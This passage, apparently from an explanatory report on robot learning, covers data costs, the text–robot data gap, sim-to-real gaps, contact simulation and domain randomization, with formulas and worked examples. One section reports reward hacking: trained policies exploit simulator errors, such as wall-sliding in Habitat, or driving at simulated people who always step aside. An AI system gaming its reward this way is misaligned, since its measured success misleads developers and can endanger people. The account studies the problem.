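| Token of web text | | | | 300 trillion tokens | Epoch AI, 2024, in Potter |
| Task for a coding agent | $200–$2,000 | | over 10,000 running environments | 24,667 tasks | Price: Barber and Denain, early 2026; the rest: Kourabi and Patel, January 2026 |
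| Hour of teleoperated robot work | $117 in China; $290 in North America for labour alone | 2.7 person-hours | one per robot | 3,591 hours | Price: *PyRUA-DataFarm*, November 2026; time: *Zetta-RSR*, November 2026; collection: *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, July 2026 |
| Simulated robot hour | $107 for the first, then $81 | about 12 seconds per demonstration on eight GPUs | depends on the number of GPUs | 600,000 demonstrations | Price: *PyRUA-DataFarm*, November 2026; time: *BioAgent-World*, November 2026; collection: *RoboCasa365*, March 2026 |
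| Scan labelled by a specialist | | | depends on specialists' time | | |
| Protein structure solved by experiment | | | depends on laboratory capacity | the Protein Data Bank | |

An example with an empty cell still costs money. Text has to be collected and cleaned, and self-play games use a lot of electricity.

The rows also use different units. A token is often less than a word. A game of chess contains perhaps a hundred labelled positions. A coding task is an exercise that a model can attempt thousands of times, rather than an example of good work. An hour of robot work might contain 25 demonstrations and many thousands of camera images, most nearly identical to the one before.

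One hour of recorded robot work is also not necessarily worth as much as another. 喻 reports that operators at Ant Lingbo, a Chinese robotics company, recorded themselves steering a robot as it picked up parcels. Some of them moved slowly and hesitated, and the model learned to stop halfway through a reach. Training succeeded only after the company had its fastest operator record a few hundred new demonstrations. Variety also matters, because model developers want new tasks and new rooms, while companies that sell recordings save money by filming the same task in the same place many times.

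The table is therefore good enough to show differences of a hundredfold or more, such as the gap in quantity between text and robot recordings. It can't show whether simulation is cheaper than teleoperation in China, because the prices are too close and *PyRUA-DataFarm* is comparing its own method with a competitor. It also omits costs after the purchase, such as computing. Li told 喻 that a team may spend 20 to 30 times the price of an hour of badly chosen data on computing before discovering the mistake.

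### Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap

The roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) gave a widely repeated estimate of the gap between text and robot data in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, an editorial in *Science Robotics*. He calculated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view everything used to train a large vision-language model, which handles both text and images. The largest teleoperation dataset reported at the time held about one year of recordings, which many robots working in parallel had collected in less than a year. At that rate, he wrote, collecting a robot dataset to match ChatGPT's would take 100,000 years.

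The editorial doesn't show the calculation, and cites a social media post by Kevin Black of the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Text alone gives roughly the same answer under ordinary assumptions:

years = (tokens × words per token) ÷ (words read per minute × minutes per year)

At three quarters of a word per token, 15 trillion tokens is 11.25 trillion words. Someone reading 250 words per minute without sleep would need 45 billion minutes, or about 86,000 years, to read them.

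How much data robots need depends heavily on which model they have to match. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 predecessor to ChatGPT, learned from about 300 billion tokens, or 1,700 years of reading. The largest current models use tens of trillions.

Goldberg's second assumption, that data collection would continue at the same speed, failed within a year if video of people counts. Figure said in August 2026 that users were uploading 30 minutes of video every second, or 4.9 years every day. At that speed, 100,000 years of video would take 56 years to collect, and Figure wants to collect it 100 times faster. But Goldberg was counting video combined with robot motion commands, which Index doesn't record. In the editorial, Goldberg notes that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video but considers it of little use for now, because computers can't recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from a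 flat picture.

Reading time is also an odd unit for robot data, because a person takes in much more through the eyes in an hour of cooking than in an hour of reading. An hour of reading at the speed above covers 20,000 tokens. Suppose a model looks at one camera image per second and represents each image with 256 tokens. An hour of video then contains about 920,000 tokens, 46 times as many. Counting tokens instead of hours therefore shrinks the gap from 100,000 years to about 2,200. This change of unit is reasonable, but it probably overcorrects, since an image of a kitchen counter adds little to the image from a second earlier.

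A robot may not need as much data as a language model. A laundry robot doesn't need a chatbot's broad knowledge of subjects such as law and history. Robots can also use models that have already learned from text and images. GPT-6 Astra, for example, controlled robot arms without any robot-specific training. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* notes that a few hundred demonstrations have sometimes been enough for a single task. However, *Robot butlers on the horizon?*, an article from Goldberg's research institute, CITRIS, says researchers expect complex physical tasks to need much more data than a chatbot needs for fluent language. A robot has to control forces and positions that text barely describes, and an error of a millimetre can make it drop a glass.

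Gasgoo's *Embodied Intelligence Data, How Long Until Supply Is Sufficient?* (2026) sets a much lower target than Goldberg's 100,000 years, which is nearly 880 million hours. It puts the entry requirement for a general robot model at 10 million hours, or about 1,100 years. Gasgoo counts 500,000 hours of high-quality data worldwide in early 2026 and calls the shortfall more than 99%, although its figures imply 95%. Neither target comes from an experiment showing that robots become generally capable at that point. The closest evidence is 易's report that Nvidia trained its GR00T 2 robot model on over 400,000 hours of first-person video, and that average progress through 72 tasks rose from 50% to 70%. More data helped, but the result doesn't show where the improvement would level off. Alan Fern, a roboticist at Oregon State University, told Rest of World, in the article on Scroll.in, that the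 plan to reach general-purpose robots through teleoperation and human video is "just very unproven".

Goldberg proposes putting robots to work before they are general-purpose. Engineers would combine learned models with conventional control methods to make the robots reliable enough to sell, and the robots would record data while doing paid work. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years by sorting over 100 million parcels. That is far more than the one year in the teleoperation dataset, but nearly all of it shows one kind of task.

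### A million examples

AlphaZero played about 1,360 games of chess per second, so a million games took about 12 minutes. It used 5,000 chips, so those games took roughly 1,000 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, they would cost about $2,000.

Collecting a million teleoperated demonstrations at the pace of *Zetta-RSR* would produce 40,000 hours of recordings. It would cost $4.7 million at the Chinese quote, or $11.6 million in North American labour alone. It would take 107,000 person-hours, or about six months for 100 operators.

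A million coding tasks at $200 to $2,000 each would cost between $200 million and $2 billion. If each took an expert one day to write, 1,000 experts would need four years.

By this count, coding tasks are the most expensive of the three, even though AI has progressed much faster at programming than at handling objects. Part of the explanation is that a model can attempt the same coding task many times, while a demonstration records one success by one robot in one room. With 64 attempts at each task, a million attempts require only 15,625 tasks, which cost $3 million to $31 million, plus the cost of computing. Labs can run over 10,000 attempts at once, so a million hour-long attempts would take about four days. Language models also start with an enormous amount of free text and code.

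A robot that learns from its own practice needs real attempts. XDOF's six stations would take nearly six years to make a million attempts, but a thousand such stations would take less than two weeks. At $20,000 each, the thousand stations would cost $20 million, which is small next to Figure's billion. For companies with this much money, then, the price of robot practice does not by itself explain decades of slow progress. Variety is harder to buy than repetition, because a thousand stations in one warehouse would all have the same lighting, while a household robot has to work in kitchens that nobody has recorded.

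## How simulators differ from reality

A simulator can reset a virtual kitchen instantly and change its lighting, furniture and crockery between attempts, so a policy can practise many times in varied conditions. But the simulator only approximates real physics, and what the policy learns may not work on a real robot.

The phrase "sim-to-real gap" covers two different things, which *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) separates. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated environment and the real one. The performance gap is the difference between a policy's score in simulation and its score in reality.

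### Defining the gaps

Call the simulated environment M_s and the real one M_r. The state *s* is the position and speed of the robot and everything around it, and the action *a* is a command to the robot. T(· | s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state. The dynamics gap is:

G_dyn = E_(s,a)∼M_r [ D( T_sim(· | s, a) ‖ T_real(· | s, a) ) ]

D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and E is the average over the states and actions that occur in the real environment. The formula compares what happens next when the simulator and the real robot start in the same state and receive the same command.

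The perception gap compares sensor readings in the same way. O(· | s) gives the probability of each possible reading in state *s*, and S_r is the collection of states that occur in reality:

G_perc = E_s∼S_r [ D( O_sim(· | s) ‖ O_real(· | s) ) ]

The performance gap needs a score for the policy π in an environment M:

J_M(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, π(bₜ)) ]

The sum runs over the time steps *t* of an attempt, and E is now the average over many attempts. The policy works from bₜ, an estimate of the state that draws on its past readings and actions. R is the reward for the action it then takes, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The performance gap is the difference between the two scores, ignoring the sign:

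G_perf = | J_M_s(π) − J_M_r(π) |

Researchers often measure the sim-to-real gap simply by comparing success rates. In *DexSim2Real* (2026), a policy trained with a standard method picked up and placed objects in 93.2% of simulated attempts and 71.5% of real ones, a gap of 21.7 percentage points.

A small performance gap between simulation and reality doesn't show that a policy works, since a policy that always fails in both has no gap. A policy can tolerate some differences between the two, so a simulator mainly needs to be accurate in the situations that matter for the task. Aljalbout and colleagues describe research in which models that were most accurate near the best solutions worked better than models that were equally accurate everywhere.

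### Four sources of the reality gap

A robot that has learned in simulation to lift a glass of water may have trouble lifting a real one. Aljalbout and colleagues group the possible causes into dynamics, perception, actuation and system design.

Simulators can also get dynamics, or how things move, wrong. For example, they rarely include the robot's battery, whose voltage drops when the motors draw a lot of power. The real arm may then be weaker than the one the policy practised with, so a quick lift falls short. Shi's lecture *Sim2Real Robot Learning* distinguishes wrong parameters from missing effects. Someone can correct the weight of a simulated glass of water by weighing the real one, but no choice of weight will reproduce the water's movement if the simulator leaves it out.

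Perception is what the robot's sensors report. Real depth cameras, which measure distance, often have missing readings at the edges of objects, and the size of their errors depends on the distance and the surface. Many simulators add random noise of a fixed size instead. A robot whose policy was trained only with this simpler noise may misjudge where an object's rim is and close its fingers on air.

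Most simulators simplify actuation, the step from a command to a movement. Their motors produce the requested force immediately, whereas real motors lag and their gears have some slack. A real robot arm may therefore move late or jerkily, especially at high speed.

System design covers the rest of the setup, including communications and safety systems. In a simulator, every message between the computer and the arm arrives on time, but on a real robot messages can arrive late or get lost, and the robot may slow down or freeze as a precaution. A policy trained without such pauses may not recover from them.

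### Why contact is hard to simulate

Contact between objects, which is part of dynamics, causes much of the trouble in tasks that involve handling things. When a finger presses on a glass, the atoms of the two surfaces repel each other. Friction comes from microscopic bumps that stick, bend and lock together. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist et al., 2026) explains that simulating these processes directly would take far too much computing for anything as large as a robot. Simulators instead use simplified rules that reproduce only the overall effects, keeping solid objects from passing through each other and slowing them down when they rub.

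Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, set out the usual rules. Let λ_N be the force that pushes two touching surfaces apart, and c_N the speed at which they separate. Leaving out corrections for bouncing and numerical errors, the Signorini condition is:

0 ≤ λ_N ⊥ c_N ≥ 0

The symbol ⊥ means that at least one of the two must be zero. Surfaces can push each other but not pull, and they stop pushing once they separate. Coulomb's law then limits the sideways friction force λ_T:

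‖λ_T‖ ≤ μλ_N

The friction coefficient μ sets the maximum friction force between two surfaces, relative to the force pressing them together. If a friction force within this limit can hold the surfaces still, they stick. Otherwise they slide, and the maximum friction force acts against the motion.

Each point of contact can stick, slide or separate, and can switch abruptly between these states. A hand that touches a tool at ten points has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible combinations of states. The forces at these points also affect each other, so the simulator has to solve for all of them together, thousands of times for each second of simulated practice.

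To do this quickly, developers take shortcuts. *CLASH* (2026) describes one that replaces the circular limit on friction with a polygon, which can make friction act in the wrong direction. With a four-sided polygon, friction on a sliding object usually acts along one of only four directions. If the object slides at 30° to the nearest of them, the friction is 30° off, and the object curves where a real one would go straight. Another shortcut treats hard surfaces as slightly springy, which lets objects sink into each other. Beker and colleagues describe a third, which simplifies the equations so that computers can solve them reliably. It can cause lift-off, where a sliding object rises from the surface, and creep, where an object that should stay put slowly slides. In a simulated hand, creep can make a firmly held object slip.

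Simulators differ in which of these errors they allow. MuJoCo is popular for RL because it is fast, but *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) notes that researchers have seen physically impossible behaviour in it when objects slip. Le Lidec and colleagues tested several common methods and found that some can greatly widen the reality gap.

Even an exact solution of these rules would not match reality, because the rules are approximations. *Data-Augmented Contact Model for Rigid Body Simulation* (2018) points out that most simulators use a single friction coefficient for all directions, although corduroy slides more easily along its ridges than across them. Real friction also varies with speed, and soft materials change shape under pressure. Sometimes the rules don't determine a unique answer. For a rigid table with four legs on a rigid floor, they determine the total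 force on the legs but not how much each leg carries. The same can happen with the fingers of a hand, so a policy that relies on force sensors may train on the wrong readings.

### A block that stops short

Suppose a robot has to push a block so that it slides 0.5 m and stops on a mark. Friction slows the block at a rate of μg, where *g* is 9.81 m/s². A block launched at speed *v* therefore slides a distance of:

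d = v² / (2μg)

The developers set the friction coefficient μ to 0.3 in the simulator. With enough practice, the policy learns to launch the block at √(2 × 0.3 × 9.81 × 0.5), or about 1.72 m/s, and the block stops on the mark every time. If μ is 0.4 on the real table, the same launch carries the block only 0.375 m instead of 0.5 m.

The reality gap here is the difference between the friction coefficients, but the performance gap depends on how the developers score the task. The success rate falls from 100% to zero if the block has to stop within 5 cm of the mark, but doesn't fall at all if 15 cm is close enough. More training in the same simulator won't help, because the policy already succeeds every time there. It would help if the robot could see where the block stopped and push it again, or if the developers had trained the policy with many different friction coefficients, a method called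 domain randomization.

A similar error can make a successful grip fail. A 500-gram mug weighs 4.9 newtons. To hold it between two fingers with a friction coefficient of 0.4, each finger has to press with at least 6.1 newtons. If the policy learns to press exactly that hard and the real coefficient is 0.3, friction can support only three quarters of the mug's weight, and the mug falls. Pressing harder would make the mug less likely to fall, but a policy that always pressed harder could crush a paper cup.

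### How training exploits errors

The block policy adapted to an error that affected every launch. Training can also steer a policy toward errors it would otherwise rarely encounter. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a strange movement scores well only because the simulator gets the physics wrong. In a simulator where objects can sink into each other, for example, a policy might learn to wedge a fingertip inside a handle. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) describes a hypothesis from 2010 that the best solutions in simulation often depend on the things the simulator models badly.

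*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong et al., 2019) describes a clear case in Habitat, a simulator for robots that navigate indoors. When a simulated robot hit a wall, it slid along it, as characters do in many video games to make steering easier. Policies trained with RL learned to use this sliding to take shortcuts around obstacles. The real robot stopped whenever it touched a wall, so the shortcuts didn't work. Eight of the nine policies tested reached their goals almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely.

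A stronger optimiser, which searches more thoroughly for high scores, makes this worse. Suppose many candidate policies all succeed 50% of the time in reality, and the simulator's errors raise or lower their scores at random, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. On average, the best of 10 candidates will score about 65% in simulation and the best of 1,000 about 82%, but both will succeed only half the time in reality. Actual candidates also differ in skill, so a longer search finds better policies as well as ones that benefit from errors. But once there is little real skill left to gain, further training mostly exploits the simulator's errors.

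### Walking and hammering

Figure's walking policy worked on a real robot without changes, even though walking involves contact at every step. Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI (2026) that this is because "the floor doesn't do anything". It stays in place however the robot steps on it. The simulator still has to model the robot's body accurately, but a slightly wrong step may not matter, because the policy can adjust the next one.

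A hammer, by contrast, responds to every force from the hand. If one finger presses harder, the handle turns a little, which changes where the other fingers touch it and therefore the forces on them. Hitting the nail then twists the hammer in the hand. If the hammer's head is 30 cm from the hand, even a 5° error in the grip moves the head by 2.6 cm, which is enough to miss the nail.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) describes the same contrast in Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas, which moves like a gymnast when it touches only the floor but very slowly when it grasps car parts. Moving slowly helps because the robot then mainly has to get its positions right, and errors in force matter less.

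Walking robots have improved only partly because the floor doesn't move. Sangbae Kim, a roboticist at MIT, told Quanta Magazine that people had tried RL on walking robots before, but robots with conventional motors broke when they made mistakes. Newer electric motors absorb impacts, and their force is nearly proportional to the current, which also makes them easier to simulate. A fixed surface such as a staircase makes the dynamics easier, but the robot still has to see where to put its feet. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild AI, told Fortune (2025) that people use vision to correct themselves continuously when they climb stairs or pick up a bottle. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics said that his company's humanoid still couldn't reliably handle every staircase.

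The evidence that hammering fails to transfer is weaker than the contrast suggests. Lee illustrates the failure with a 2017 video in which a policy trained by trial and error holds a hammer awkwardly. But the hand in the video is simulated, so the video shows that RL can produce a strange grip without showing that a good grip would fail on a real robot.

In *SimToolReal*, Kedia, Lum and colleagues (2026) trained one policy entirely in simulation, on randomly generated objects with a handle and a head, then tested it on a real five-fingered hand with tools it had never practised with. The policy could pick up a hammer, turn it in the hand and swing it. It did better with a 36-gram hammer than with a 331-gram mallet. Over 120 trials with all the tools, losing track of the tool's position caused 44% of the failures. The rest were dropped tools, incomplete turns in the hand and failed grasps,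 which all involve contact.

However, Kedia and colleagues scored how closely the tool followed a planned path, not whether it did its job, and they warn that following the path does not guarantee success in tasks that need a lot of force. Hammering a nail is one of the challenges roboticist Benjie Holson set for robots in January 2026, and Understanding AI knew of no solution as of September. So a swing learned in simulation can transfer to a real robot, but it is much less clear that the robot can then drive in a nail.

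*DexSim2Real* also found a larger gap for tool use. The same policy's success rate fell by 21.7 points in picking and placing and by 29.4 points in tool use, from 57.8% in simulation to 28.4% in reality. With the researchers' improved method, the gaps shrank to 4.5 and 9.4 points, and the policy succeeded in 67.8% of real attempts at tool use. A task that transfers badly with one method may therefore transfer fairly well with another.

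### Cloth, liquids and people

A hammer keeps its shape, so six numbers are enough to describe its position and orientation. A simulated T-shirt made of 1,000 connected points needs 3,000 numbers for the positions of those points alone. The shirt also touches itself in many places, which change with every fold. Water moves in a glass as a robot lifts it, shifting the weight from side to side. Developers can simulate cloth and liquids in more detail, but this takes more computing and loses some of the speed that made simulation worthwhile.

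Simulators have no equivalent of Coulomb's law for human behavior. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, simulated people usually follow fixed patterns of movement and react to the robot in simple ways. A policy can exploit these simplifications like any other simulator error. For example, if simulated people always step aside, a robot may learn to drive straight at them.

### Measuring how good a simulator is

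Nobody can calculate the full dynamics gap of a real robot, because that would require knowing the true probability of every outcome. A cheaper test is to record a real robot's commands and movements, give the same commands to the simulator, and compare the results. This gives the offline replay error:

E_replay = (1/T) Σₜ ‖sₜ^sim − sₜ^real‖²

Here T is the number of time steps, and sₜ^sim and sₜ^real are the simulated and real states at step *t*. For the block launched at 1.72 m/s, the simulated block is 2.0 cm ahead of the real one after 0.2 seconds, 7.8 cm after 0.4 seconds and 12.5 cm after 0.6 seconds. The average squared error in position is about 74 cm², or a typical error of 8.6 cm.

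This test needs no new robot time, but it covers only the movements in the recording. It also may not reveal which part of the simulator is wrong. As Aljalbout and colleagues point out, a block can be hard to push because it is heavy, because the surface is rough, or both.

Kadian and colleagues introduced a measure of whether policies that do better in simulation also do better in reality. They called it the sim-to-real correlation coefficient (SRCC):

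SRCC = Σᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ)² )

Here xᵢ is the simulated score of policy *i*, yᵢ is its real score, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over the policies. A value near 1 means the scores rise together almost in a straight line, and a value near 0 means the simulated scores are little help in predicting the real ones. For success rates in Habitat, the SRCC was 0.18. It rose to 0.844 when the researchers turned off the sliding and chose the best level of random error in the robot's movements, although they chose these settings using the same nine policies. The real tests took 40.5 hours, compared with less than a minute in simulation.

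A high SRCC can still hide serious mistakes. Suppose five policies get these scores:

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success in reality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% |
| B | 85% | 70% |
| C | 80% | 75% |
| D | 30% | 20% |
| E | 10% | 5% |

The SRCC is 0.96, mainly because the simulator separates the three good policies from the two bad ones. But it ranks the three good ones in reverse order, so a developer who relied on the simulator would choose A, which succeeds 15 percentage points less often than C in reality. Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order, is 0.6.

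*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five actual policies on nine tabletop tasks, in three simulators and on a real robot, and found similar mistakes. When the researchers changed the lighting and image quality, the policy that did best on the real robot came fourth in one simulator, and the rank correlation between that simulator and the real robot was zero. When they reworded the instructions instead, the same simulator ranked all five policies correctly. Each policy had only five real attempts per task and type of change, so the real ranking may be partly due to chance. The best simulator had an average rank correlation of 0.70, which rose to 0.875 after the policies trained on a few demonstrations in that simulator.

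Other recent results are better. *RoboWorld* (2026) uses a neural network as the simulator. Its results for eight policies correlated closely with their results on real robots, with an SRCC of 0.989 and a rank correlation of 0.970. Testing all eight took 100 GPU-hours.

Even a simulator that ranks existing policies this well may be a poor place to train new ones. The test covers only situations that existing policies reach, but training can lead a new policy into situations where nobody has checked the simulator.

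## Domain randomization and other ways to transfer a policy

Developers who can't make a simulator accurate can still train a policy that tolerates its errors. The usual method, domain randomization, trains the policy in many simulated worlds with varied physics and appearance so that it also works in the real one. Developers can also correct the simulator with real measurements, train the policy to adapt during an attempt at the task, or mix simulated and real data.

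### The objective and the training procedure

Let ξ stand for the simulator's settings, such as friction, weights, delays and lighting. Developers choose a distribution ρ over these settings. M_ξ is the simulated world with settings ξ, and J is again the expected score. Domain randomization looks for the policy with the best average score:

π* = arg max_π E_ξ∼ρ [ J_M_ξ(π) ]

The real world doesn't appear in this formula. Developers hope that it resembles one of the simulated worlds, or that a policy that copes with all of them will cope with it too. Training works as follows:

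1. Developers choose a range for each setting, often centred on a measured value.
2. At the start of each attempt, the program draws a random value for every setting. Weight and friction stay the same until the attempt ends, while delays and sensor noise can change at every time step.
3. The policy makes the attempt and the simulator scores it.
4. RL makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely.
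5. After many attempts, developers test the policy on a real robot. If it fails, they change the ranges and train again.

Steps 2 to 4 run entirely on computers, so they have the high throughput that makes simulation attractive. Step 5 still requires time on a robot and human judgement.

### One launch speed for many tables

Suppose the developers of the block-pushing robot don't know how rough the table is. They train it with friction coefficients from 0.2 to 0.5, all equally likely. The robot gets one push and can't tell which table it has, so it has to use the same launch speed on all of them.

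The speed with the smallest worst-case miss is 1.67 m/s. At that speed, the block slides 71 cm on the smoothest table and 29 cm on the roughest, so it can miss the 50 cm mark by 21 cm in either direction. On the real table, where the coefficient is 0.4, it misses by 14 cm. The policy trained with a single wrong coefficient of 0.3 missed by 12.5 cm. Randomization has made the robot less accurate on this table but prevents very large misses on others.

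Maximising the average score can lead to a different choice. If an attempt succeeds when the block stops within 5 cm of the mark, the best speed is 2.10 m/s. At that speed, the block stops close enough on the roughest 30% of the range but overshoots by more than 60 cm on the smoothest table.

A robot that can see where the block stopped and push it again does much better. Even if it keeps its original friction estimate, its second push leaves the block only 4 cm from the mark when the coefficient is 0.4. If it also records the block's launch speed v and sliding distance d, it can calculate the coefficient from μ = v²/(2gd) and get the block to the mark with the second push.

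### From finding objects to turning a Rubik's cube

OpenAI carried out much of the early work. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. They trained it only on simulated images with deliberately unrealistic colours and patterns, varied the lighting and camera position, and added up to ten other objects as distractions.

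The network was off by about 1.5 cm on average on real webcam images, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot used its estimates to pick up the right object in 38 of 40 cluttered scenes. Accuracy dropped considerably when the training images contained fewer than 1,000 different combinations of textures. The network only located the object, and ordinary motion-planning software moved the arm, so the experiment didn't test whether a learned grasp would transfer.

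In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) varied the simulator's physics instead. Their robot arm had to push a puck to within 7 cm of a random target, a task much like the sliding block. They randomized 95 settings, including the weight of each part of the arm and the delay between commands. Training took about 8 hours on 100 processor cores.

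The score recorded only whether the puck was at the target, so an untrained policy that always missed would have had nothing to learn from. Peng and colleagues solved this by also treating failed attempts as successful pushes to wherever the puck ended up.

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized, with memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Randomized, sees the last eight steps | 87% | 70% | 20 |
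| Randomized, no memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Not randomized, no memory | 51% | 0% | 10 |

The benefit of randomization is clear even from so few trials, but the benefit of memory is less certain. Peng and colleagues also tried leaving out one setting at a time from the randomization. The success rate on the real robot fell to 48% with fixed puck friction, 29% with a fixed delay between commands and 25% without sensor noise. Getting the friction right was therefore only part of the problem, even for sliding a puck across a table.

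A year later, in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to one requested orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent more than 80 seconds on one turn or completed 50 turns. The median over ten real trials was 13 turns with randomization and zero without it. Leaving out only the varied physics reduced the median to 2, and so did leaving out only the effects added because the simulator didn't model them, such as motor delays and slack in the gears.

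With randomization, the policy needed about 100 years of simulated experience to reach a level that took 3 years in a single fixed world. On OpenAI's computers this meant 50 hours instead of an hour and a half, a modest delay. Collecting the same experience on real hands would have been infeasible, especially since the hand kept breaking during the tests.

The same policy still did much better in simulation, where its median was 50 turns. The real trials ranged from 1 turn to 50. Some failed when an edge of the block caught in a screw hole that the simulated hand didn't have, and varying the friction or weight would not have prepared the policy for that. Andrychowicz and colleagues also withheld the hand's touch sensors from the policy because they couldn't simulate the readings well. This removed one source of error but left the policy without a sense of touch.

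### Letting the simulator get harder

The ranges are hard to choose. If they are too narrow, the real world may fall outside them, but an untrained policy may never succeed in ranges that are too wide, and so never get a useful training signal. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) automated the choice with automatic domain randomization.

Each setting λᵢ has a lower limit φᵢ^L and an upper limit φᵢ^H, and the program draws its value uniformly between them. At first both limits equal a single starting value, so there is only one simulated world. From time to time, the program fixes one setting at one of its limits and tests the policy there. If the policy's average score is above a high threshold, the program moves that limit outwards. If the score is below a low threshold, it moves the limit back in. By the end of training, gravity in the simulated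 worlds ranged from 6 to 14 m/s², and the heaviest Rubik's cube weighed more than four times as much as the lightest.

Widening the ranges makes practice harder as the policy improves, as playing against itself did for AlphaZero. In simulated tests, policies trained with wide, fixed ranges from the start learned much more slowly.

Akkaya and colleagues first tried the method on the block. They compared it with manually set ranges, training each policy for two weeks. Both policies had a median of 50 turns in simulation. On the real hand, the median was 11.5 with the automatic method and 1 with the manual ranges. Longer training on more computers raised the automatic method's median to 42. They also reran the 2018 policy, whose median had fallen from 13 to 2, presumably because the hand and its surroundings had changed since then.

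For the Rubik's cube, ordinary software worked out the moves and the robot hand had to carry them out. The policy trained for several months and accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience. In ten trials, it completed half of a difficult scramble 60% of the time and the full scramble 20% of the time. With manually set randomization ranges, the hand never got halfway. The full scramble takes 43 consecutive steps, so a 20% success rate corresponds to about 96% per step if all steps are equally hard.

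These results depended on a cube with built-in sensors that measured how far each face had turned. When the hand had to rely on cameras for this too, it completed half the scramble in 20% of trials and the full scramble in none. The cameras were useful only because the vision model was trained with randomization. A model trained without it misjudged the cube's orientation by 4° in simulation and 129° in reality, compared with 6.5° and 7.8° for a model trained with it.

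Robot hands have since become more versatile, as Kedia and colleagues' tool-handling policy shows.

### Correcting the simulator

System identification means measuring the real robot and its surroundings and setting the simulator to match. In the block example, one real push is enough. If a launch at 1.72 m/s carries the block 37.5 cm, the friction coefficient must be 0.4, and a policy retrained with that value will hit the target. But each new table would need its own measurement, and a household robot encounters many surfaces.

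Developers use the same approach for motor delays, control rates and other properties of the robot. Shi describes a version for legged robots that chooses movements expected to reveal the most about the unknown settings. Developers can also combine measurement with randomization by centring the ranges on the measured values, as OpenAI did for its robotic hand.

Measuring parameters doesn't help when the simulator leaves out an effect altogether. In that case developers can train a residual model, which predicts the simulator's error and adds a correction:

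sₜ₊₁ ≈ f_sim(sₜ, aₜ) + r(sₜ, aₜ)

Here f_sim is the simulator's prediction of the next state, and r is the correction learned from real recordings. Learning r doesn't require knowing what causes the simulator's error, but the correction is only reliable in situations similar to the recorded ones.

The best-known success with residual models is in drone racing. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that flies through a course of square gates using only its own camera, motion sensors and computer. The researchers first trained a policy in simulation, then used it to fly the drone around the real track while external cameras recorded the drone's exact position. From these flights they built one model of the errors in the simulated physics and another of the errors in the drone's estimates of its own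 position. They added both models to the simulator and continued training the policy.

Swift then raced three human champions, who had practised on the track for a week. It won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. A pilot could win 15 of 25 races against equally good opponents by luck, but Swift also flew the fastest race, beating the best human time by half a second. Its advantages included a reaction time of 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for expert pilots, but the pilots' cameras delivered four times as many images per second as Swift's.

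This is a clear but narrow case of a physical skill reaching the top human level with most of the practice in simulation. The corrections came from one track and one type of drone, and Swift's vision could fail if the lighting changed. The human pilots could carry on after a crash if their drone still flew, but Swift had no training in how to recover.

### Learning to adapt

Shi compares ordinary domain randomization to robust control, in which one fixed strategy has to work under all conditions. The alternative is adaptive control, in which the strategy changes with the conditions, but the robot usually can't measure those conditions directly.

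Teacher-student training avoids this problem by using privileged information, meaning facts that are available in the simulator but not on the real robot. Developers first use RL to train a teacher policy π(*x*, *e*), which receives the robot's state *x* and the exact conditions *e*, such as the friction and the shape of the ground. They then train a student policy to copy the teacher's actions using only what the real robot can sense, such as its recent joint angles, and deploy only the student.

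The second stage is imitation learning, with the teacher in place of a human demonstrator. The teacher can supply an action to copy in any number of simulated situations, whereas a teleoperated demonstration takes minutes of someone's time.

*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) introduced rapid motor adaptation, a variant for walking robots. One network first compresses the conditions *e* into a short list of numbers, *z*, and a base policy learns to walk using *x* and *z*. A second network, the adaptation module, learns to estimate *z* from the robot's recent movements and commands by reducing the squared error ‖ẑ − z‖², where ẑ is the estimate. If a foot slides further than expected, the estimate changes and the robot adjusts its steps, much as the block-pushing robot corrects its second push.

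Kumar and colleagues trained both parts entirely in simulation. They then ran them on a real four-legged robot without calibrating the simulator or training further on the robot. The robot walked over rocks, sand, long vegetation, stairs and slippery ground.

A policy with memory can also learn to adapt without a separate module. In the 2018 experiments with the robot hand, policies without memory achieved a median of 3.5 turns of the block, compared with 13 for the policy with memory. After five seconds of simulated handling, the contents of the memory were enough to predict with 80% accuracy whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

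The later Rubik's cube policy behaved similarly. In simulation, each flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds less once the policy had practised for a while within an attempt. When the researchers erased its memory, it slowed down again. The policy's parameters stayed the same throughout, so the improvement came from what it had stored about that particular cube and hand.

### Training on simulated and real data together

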